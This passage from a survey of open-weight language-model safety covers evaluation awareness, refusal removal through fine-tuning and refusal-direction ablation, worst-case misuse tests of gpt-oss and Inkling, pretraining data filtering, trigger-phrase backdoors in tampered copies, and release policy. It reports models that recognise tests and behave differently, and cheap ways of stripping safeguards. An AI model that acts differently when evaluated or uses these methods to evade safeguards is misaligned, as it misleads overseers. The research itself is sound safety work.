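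Gemma 4 showed even a weak or ambiguous sign of test awareness in only 1.3% of 3,000 replies, and Nemotron in 0.17%. An evaluator who read only the replies might conclude that these models can't tell tests from ordinary use. Steering Qwen3 8B's internal states towards the test-like side raised its average awareness score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Heidari and colleagues needed access to internal states for their main experiments, but they needed the OLMo 3 base models only to show that the distinction begins before post-training. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives further evidence of a gap between a model's internal states and its replies. It reworded test prompts until a model's answers about whether it was being tested were worse than chance, yet a classifier using the same model's internal states still had an AUC of at least 0.98.

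In the same study, shifting the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random shifts of the same kind did not raise it. A model's safety score may therefore depend partly on whether it treats the situation as a test. But the study used 200 requests and one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

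### Whether the findings apply to closed models

The most capable models are mostly closed, so findings from open models may not apply to them. Arditi and colleagues warn that their own findings may not hold for larger models or the best proprietary ones. Size is part of the problem. Qi and colleagues compared models with 7 billion weights, and Reblitz-Richardson's largest model had 20 billion, so these results may not apply even to the largest open models.

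Outsiders can't look for a refusal direction in a closed model, but they can sometimes repeat an experiment on one through hosted fine-tuning, as two studies in the CSET survey did. In one, fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples weakened their refusals, as did training on about 50,000 ordinary instructions. In the other, GPT-3 and the first Llama both showed the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to infer that B is A.

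The memorisation findings also partly held for closed models. Fine-tuning increased their recall of books, as it did for open models, and closed products reproduced some of the books that Llama had memorised.

Evidence on the first few tokens is less direct. Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic let API users write the beginning of Claude's reply, so its models could face the same attack. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether closed models would continue misaligned actions that someone else had started for them. Claude 3 Haiku avoided doing so about 58% of the time, Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92% and GPT-5.2 about 94%. Release date predicted a model's score better than size did. These results fit the idea that older closed models shared the weakness and that newer training has reduced it. However, continuing misaligned actions differs from completing a harmful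 answer, so the test doesn't show how deep these models' refusal training goes.

Evaluation awareness also occurs in closed models. Heidari and colleagues cite reports of it from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. These reports don't show that closed models represent tests internally in the same way as open-weight models.

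Findings about behaviour have a better record of transfer to closed models than findings about mechanisms, mainly because outsiders can test them. The refusal direction works differently in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two small open models of similar age, so it may not work the same way in a much larger closed model with different post-training. Checking would require access to that model's internal states. Closed models also have drawbacks for research, because they have hidden components and their versions change. Researchers who want to know how safe an open-weight model is can study that model itself.

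### The cost of running the largest models

Researchers could narrow the capability gap by studying the largest open-weight models, but few academic groups can afford to run them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base has 1.6 trillion weights, while most models in the CSET survey have between 7 and 70 billion and fit on one graphics processor or a small cluster.

At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model takes up about 1.6 terabytes. Heidari and colleagues used Nvidia H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty of them would hold the weights but leave no room for the text being processed, so a laboratory would realistically need three servers with eight processors each. Solaiman and colleagues used a price of about $200,000 for eight processors in their estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. At that price, the processors alone would cost around $600,000.

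The post-trained V4-Pro, with its expert layers at 4 bits, should fit on two such servers. A researcher comparing the two models therefore needs more hardware for the base model than for the assistant. Experts that V4-Pro doesn't use for one token still have to be available because it may use them for the next.

How much limited hardware matters depends on the experiment. Computing the probability of a few hundred passages takes one pass through the model for each, so a researcher could keep most of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk if they can accept a slow calculation. Experiments that change internal states and generate new replies each time are much harder. Heidari and colleagues ran 3,374 steering experiments with 1,000 prompts each, but left out Gemma 4 31B and the Nemotron model for lack of computing power, although both are less than a thirtieth of the size of V4-Pro.

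Fine-tuning needs even more memory. Updating every weight with a common training algorithm takes about 16 bytes per weight, so V4-Pro-Base would need 25.6 terabytes, the combined memory of 320 H100 processors. Low-rank adaptation, the method Morris used on gpt-oss, avoids most of the extra memory but still requires loading the original weights. Renting processors spreads the cost, and shared research infrastructure could lower it. A commercial host would remove the hardware problem, but it may offer only the assistant version of a model and return only text.

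Some researchers work with very large base models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has 671 billion weights, for emergent misalignment and finds a partial effect. In other cases, researchers have no large base model to download. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predict people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions do. Its best predictor was Qwen2.5-72B, but it notes that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes.

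A group with one eight-processor server could start its work on V4 with V4-Flash-Base. The model's 284 billion weights take less than 300 gigabytes at 8 bits each, under half of the server's memory. The group could run most of its experiments on that server and rent larger machines only to check the main result on V4-Pro-Base.

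## Tests of the misuse that open release permits

A developer can't monitor how people use model weights they have downloaded, or stop them by banning their accounts. These users also don't have to run the separate programs that filter prompts and replies in the developer's own product.

A model's refusals come with its weights, but further training can remove them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had consistently undone earlier attempts to make safeguards permanent. Removing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, also takes little compute.

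Publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a permanent risk because nobody can recall the copies, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Before release, a developer therefore needs to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards, and testing only the version that still refuses harmful requests isn't enough.

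### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of releasing gpt-oss before it did so in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker and fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed that the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

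The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on practice hacking challenges.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability in both domains. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

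| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
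| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or misusing tools.

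Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because those models didn't get the same fine-tuning or tools. But the study may understate what an attacker could achieve, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try adding back the hazardous documents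 that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, so a score doesn't translate directly into a probability of harm.

### The test of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar test of Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. None found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models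 allowed.

The company published no scores and didn't name the models it used for comparison, so outsiders can't judge how close the result was. It also describes training the models only to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at the dangerous tasks too. The Inkling test is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's about what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

### Marginal and cumulative risk

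Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk, which makes sense for a single release. If a model gives the same help as one that anyone can already download, withholding it prevents little harm.

Small increases in risk can add up because each release changes what is already available. Suppose the best open-weight model can complete 40% of some dangerous task and a new one can complete 42%. The developer can reasonably argue that two points make little difference. But if ten developers in turn each improve on the last model by two points, the figure reaches 60%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. It recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable, so they can compare each release with a fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method.

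Competition makes this harder to avoid. Part of the case for releasing Inkling was that people could already download models of comparable or greater strength. Any developer that isn't in the lead can make that argument truthfully, even if the earlier releases were mistakes.

Total risk also depends on how well society can defend itself. Thinking Machines argues that a model too dangerous to publish today may be less dangerous later, for example after defenders have used it to find and fix software flaws. This is plausible for cybersecurity if people install the fixes, but less convincing for biology, where new vaccines and other defences can take years to develop.

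The choice of baseline also matters. An open-weight model that only matches a closed one can still add risk, because the closed model's provider can block dangerous requests. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open-weight and closed models, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm the model could cause later, because people may build better tools around it or find better ways to fine-tune it. It also says that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so in many cases nobody has measured the marginal risk.

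### Removing hazardous text before pretraining

A developer can try to keep a model from learning hazardous information instead of training it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data for one model unfiltered and, for the others, removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a second program to keep the harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

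The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Models can do well on it without the relevant knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they didn't show the model the options together, but computed the probability of each answer separately, adjusted for its length, and took the most likely one as the model's choice. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably fall.

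More importantly, the researchers report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. That is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added in post-training had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes hazardous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

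Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they also received the abstract. An attacker could supply such text with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with that tool could read the text without a model, so the model adds little. This reply works well for simple facts, but less well for a technical paper that the reader can't understand alone. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail the questions even with the abstract. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the text in the prompt.

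The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect collecting good training text to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also small and weak by current standards and had no instruction tuning.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that mild filtering may achieve very little. The company filtered hazardous text from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, perhaps because half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from.

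### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within each document. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

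Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. With 1/7,000 of the training computation, an unfiltered model could do as well on medical text as the largest model trained without medical tokens. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. *DETER* (2026) cites another finding from the same work, that filtering is less effective if it starts later in pretraining.

Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the lost medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage for document filtering over post-training methods. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures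 of recovery, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the order-of-magnitude advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not apply generally.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models, which had up to 3 billion weights, became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins, and the effect again grew with model size. But training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability, for at most $79 in computing for the largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so an attacker wouldn't face the data problem that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

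Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and that 10,000 training steps are enough to restore the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models resisted for that long, so the real cost could be higher. Still, Maiwald and colleagues put a run of 10,000 steps at about $50, so even one five times as long would cost only about $250. If filtering gives lasting protection, it is because suitable text is hard to get, not because computing is expensive.

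### Why hacking skills are harder to filter

Filtering works best for knowledge found in a few identifiable documents. As Thinking Machines points out, much of biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents work, and a model can't easily derive these by reasoning. A developer can remove the documents that contain them without making the model worse at most other things. The company warns that a capable model might still work out some of what was removed.

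Hacking depends much more on general skills. A model that can read code, find bugs and operate a computer can already do much of what an attacker needs, and defenders need the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities that are as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems. The gpt-oss tests also suggest that limiting hacking ability this way would be difficult. If poor time management and tool use were holding the model back more than a lack of hacking knowledge, training it to be a better programming assistant would probably make it a better hacker too.

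Filtering also seems to be a poor way to change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which removing toxic text from pretraining data didn't reliably make models safer and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

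### What a base model adds to the risk

If a developer has already published an assistant, also publishing its base model saves attackers very little work. The base model has no refusal training, but attackers can already remove the assistant's refusals easily.

The base model is also less useful to most attackers, because it follows instructions poorly. It may answer many harmful requests, as Llama 2's base model did in tests by Qi and colleagues, but those answers may be vague or wrong. Someone who wants help with a long task would probably do better with an assistant whose refusals have been removed, since it keeps its training in reasoning and using tools.

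A base model could still help an attacker if its pretraining data contained hazardous documents, because it may recite memorised passages that post-training has made the assistant less likely to produce. It also lacks any safeguard that the developer added later, such as circuit breaking or unlearning. This makes little difference at present, because attackers can remove those safeguards by fine-tuning. If researchers develop a post-training safeguard that withstands fine-tuning, publishing the base model would let attackers avoid it. Filtering the pretraining data doesn't have this weakness, since it affects the base model too.

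The tests of gpt-oss and Inkling don't measure the added risk from releasing base weights, because both started from post-trained models. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't measure it either, since it compares filtered with unfiltered training. Researchers could give two teams the same budget and tasks, with one starting from a base model and the other from the corresponding assistant. DeepSeek-V4 and OLMo 3 would suit this test because their developers published both versions. Without such a comparison, the view that base weights add little risk rests on reasoning about what attackers need, though that reasoning seems sound for current models.

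Publishing the base model also helps safety by letting outsiders check a developer's claim to have filtered out hazardous text. They can compute the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect answers about the removed subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If the model favors correct answers much more often than chance, either the filter missed something or the model learned the material from other text. An assistant is harder to test because it may refuse questions it could answer correctly, and post-training may have reintroduced some of the removed material.

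A low score is less conclusive, since the model may be bad at the subject. O'Brien and colleagues could rule this out because they had trained an otherwise similar model on unfiltered data, and they published both models. Commercial developers are unlikely to train a second large model just for this comparison. For gpt-oss, outsiders have neither an unfiltered version nor the original base model. They can only test the assistant, or a modified copy such as the one Morris made.

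### How far open-weight models are behind

The gpt-oss tests date from August 2025, and newer open-weight models are much more capable. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates from 2024 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in general ability.

AISI has measured the gap directly for cybersecurity. In mid-2026 it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

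| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Months behind on short tasks | 4 | 5 |
| Result on the 32-step attack | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one long run on a network | About $46 | $1.19 |

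The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In its 2025 tests, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models appear to be catching up. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

The gap may widen again. AISI saw unusually large improvements in two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and its results don't show how soon open-weight models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking tasks but still far behind the leading American models.

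Safeguards did little to limit any of these models, even before anyone tried to remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI needed only a few more attempts to get an answer. K3 helped with both exploit development and attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a study by the non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI put the model's capabilities in both areas a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

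CAISI assessed the same model slightly more favourably. In its view, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. The model's safeguards allowed exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI compared it with, which implies that they blocked some. The two evaluations probably used different questions. The difference between their results matters little for people who run the model themselves because, as CAISI notes, they can get round the safeguards anyway.

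Z.ai took more care with its next model. The company released the weights only after two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Recorded misuse

These tests show what models can do for an attacker, but not what attackers have done with them. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's own investigations for reports of people using language models to write phishing messages and exploits. OpenAI can investigate because it can see how people use its products. Nobody has a similar record for a model running on a private computer, and the victim of a phishing message usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote it.

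Counts of known cases tend to understate the misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones. A low count is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare, but the lack of records doesn't show that it is common either. An attacker may prefer a more capable closed model, or may not need a language model at all.

### Tampered copies

Open release also creates a risk for people who download a model in good faith. Instead of the developer's original files, many of them use a compressed copy that fits on their computer or a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Anyone can publish such a copy under a similar name. Some uploaders advertise "uncensored" versions of well-known models, but others could hide what they changed.

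Someone could fine-tune an open-weight model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. This is called a backdoor. A user is very unlikely to find it by trying phrases at random, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ phrases of just three tokens.

Users can check whether a file is the developer's original by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents do. A matching checksum doesn't prove that the original is safe, and checksums can't verify compressed or fine-tuned copies, which always differ from the original. Users who need a compressed copy are safest downloading the original weights and compressing them themselves. Researchers can compare a fine-tuned copy's weights or output probabilities with the original's, but a backdoor may barely affect the probabilities of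 ordinary text.

A copy can also become less safe than the original by accident. The researchers who weakened circuit breaking by training on Wikipedia articles used no harmful text. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions could weaken the model's safeguards in the same way, so it has to repeat the safety tests on its own version.

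## Release decisions and ways to give researchers access

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish weights, because few laws require or forbid it. In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a dispute began over whether governments should intervene. According to Anthropic, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

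### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

More than 200 organisations, nearly all companies, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among them. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI can support open-weight models in general and worry about the most powerful ones without contradicting itself. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to releasing a model.

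Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access, more competition and less dependence on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban.

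Research supports part of this argument. Thinking Machines points out that the field knows how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could study open weights. But the signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker when applied to repairs. When a flaw is found in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix and users have good reason to install it. When researchers found the refusal direction in Llama, nobody could fix the copies people had already downloaded, and an attacker would have no reason to switch to a safer version.

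Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with it on access, competition and customers' control, and that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone cause a pandemic quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

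Amodei wants governments to require developers to test any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing it. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation. He thinks testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it, for instance with modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched.

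Testing before release makes particular sense for open weights, since a developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander finds Anthropic's support for models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If models that fail the tests can't be released, testing might then keep the strongest open models off the market without an explicit ban.

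The same test could also be harder for open-weight models to pass. A closed model might pass because its provider filters requests and blocks abusive users, but an open-weight model would have to be safe without any safeguard that attackers can remove. This standard is reasonable if the danger is real, but it would favour companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

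The Next Web disputes Anthropic's position by citing the company's own experience. In June 2026, a US export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide and objected that other models had the same capability. The Next Web argues that restrictions on open weights would fail for the same reason, because only people who follow the rules would lose the capability. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei is asking for tests, not for restrictions on a whole category of model.

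### Staying a few months behind the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo at the Allen Institute and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the safest realistic arrangement is for open-weight models to stay slightly behind the best closed ones, so that providers can control access to each new level of capability for several months while others prepare for its wider release. Interconnects is also a signatory of the letter.

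Lambert argues that a ban would achieve less, because developers around the world can train strong models and criminals wouldn't obey it. A ban could leave Americans with models that refuse security work while attackers use unrestricted Chinese ones. Heavy regulation might also lead people to think they no longer need to prepare.

He has doubts about how long the arrangement can last. He estimates that K3 shortened the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, and he considers even nine months short. He also thinks an open-weight model that was clearly ahead of all others would pose serious risks. Nobody is responsible for preventing this, since the gap depends on how quickly a few competing companies make progress. In July he thought publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would do relatively little harm, but he admitted there was very little public evidence on its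 hacking abilities. He therefore wants governments and others without a financial stake to build their own capacity to evaluate models quickly.

A delay of a few months may be long enough to fix software flaws, but on Amodei's account it is far too short to prepare for a new pathogen. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so he thinks a small attack would probably prompt governments to ban open weights in time. He also gives the best objection to this view, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that a small attack may not come first. Even if one did, a ban couldn't recall the weights people already had.

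Being a few months behind matters little for most of the safety research described so far, because researchers can learn how refusal or memorisation works from last year's model. But Lambert discusses when developers publish weights, not which version they publish. He calls K3 the strongest open model ever released, yet researchers still can't compare it with its base model.

### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should depend on evidence of its safety. Under their plan, most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded an agreed risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as medical researchers apply for data from the UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, an isolated environment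 that doesn't give them the weights. AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and testing methods. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

Özcan and colleagues' best evidence for common standards is how differently companies treat similar models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same risks. Still, if two models are similarly dangerous, one developer's precautions achieve little when another developer publishes its model's weights.

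This is also the main weakness of the plan, since tiers work only if all leading developers adopt them. Restricted downloads are also risky because any approved researcher could leak the weights. Meta tried this approach with the first LLaMA models in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. A sandbox prevents that kind of leak, but researchers can do only what its operator allows.

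Özcan and colleagues discuss researcher access in more detail than the letter, Amodei or Lambert. But in their recommendations to developers, they don't specify whether approved researchers should get the base model, the assistant or both. They also warn that publishing training data and code along with the weights gives attackers more material to use. Many of the best memorisation studies depend on having all three, so a strict tier system could make this research harder.

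The letter's signatories ask policymakers to fund computing for researchers, as well as shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They don't ask closed-model developers to give researchers more access. Amodei doesn't propose this in his reply either, and neither document mentions base models.

### What governments have decided

In a July 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence, and being ready to act if the risks grew. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

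Trump's policy is based on voluntary testing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to models so that they can find and fix software flaws. The order expressly rules out requiring a licence or approval to publish a model.

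The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that administration officials then told companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the tests would not cover open-weight models. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the government hadn't published the testing framework. If the report is right, the programme covers closed models, which a provider can change or withdraw after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

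Later measures haven't changed this approach. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September that includes audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027).

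By late November, the administration was considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. A White House official described strong support for open weights as long-standing policy. Two Republican House committee chairs want to go further and bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

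Such a ban could affect safety research more than the testing rules do. Several of the largest available base models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base, are Chinese. Depending on how Congress defined a contractor, a ban might stop a university with federal contracts from studying them. The committee chairs also want American open-weight developers to get more computing resources. Those developers might eventually produce alternatives, but they could still keep the base models private.

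Another option is export controls. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from only the documentation and information duties, and only if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires some businesses to get a separate agreement.

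The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is well above the threshold. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are public.

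The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice on complying with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that, for open-weight models, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. For models with systemic risk, it also calls for companies to give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. This provision comes closest of all these policies to addressing researcher access, but it covers only evaluation of particular risks. The Act doesn't mention base models. The American measures, as reported, don't deal with base models or give independent researchers a right to study closed models.

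### When a provider withdraws a model

Without such a right, researchers depend on providers' decisions. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would stop offering code-davinci-002, a model on which many published results depended. OpenAI had designed it for programming, but language researchers valued it because it was the base model for some of the GPT-3.5 assistants and because they could use the API to get log-probabilities for text they supplied.

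OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement, a chat model whose API did not return log-probabilities at the time. Researchers who switched therefore lost access to both the base model and log-probabilities. After they complained, OpenAI let them apply to keep using code-davinci-002 through its Researcher Access Program.

That offer helped people in the middle of a study, but it made their results harder to check because anyone who wanted to repeat an experiment also had to apply. OpenAI could still end the arrangement at any time, and researchers couldn't keep a copy of the model because OpenAI had never published the weights. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 shows that a government order can interrupt research just as suddenly, even if the provider objects.

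### What each arrangement gives a researcher

Several arrangements provide more than an ordinary API without immediate publication of the weights.

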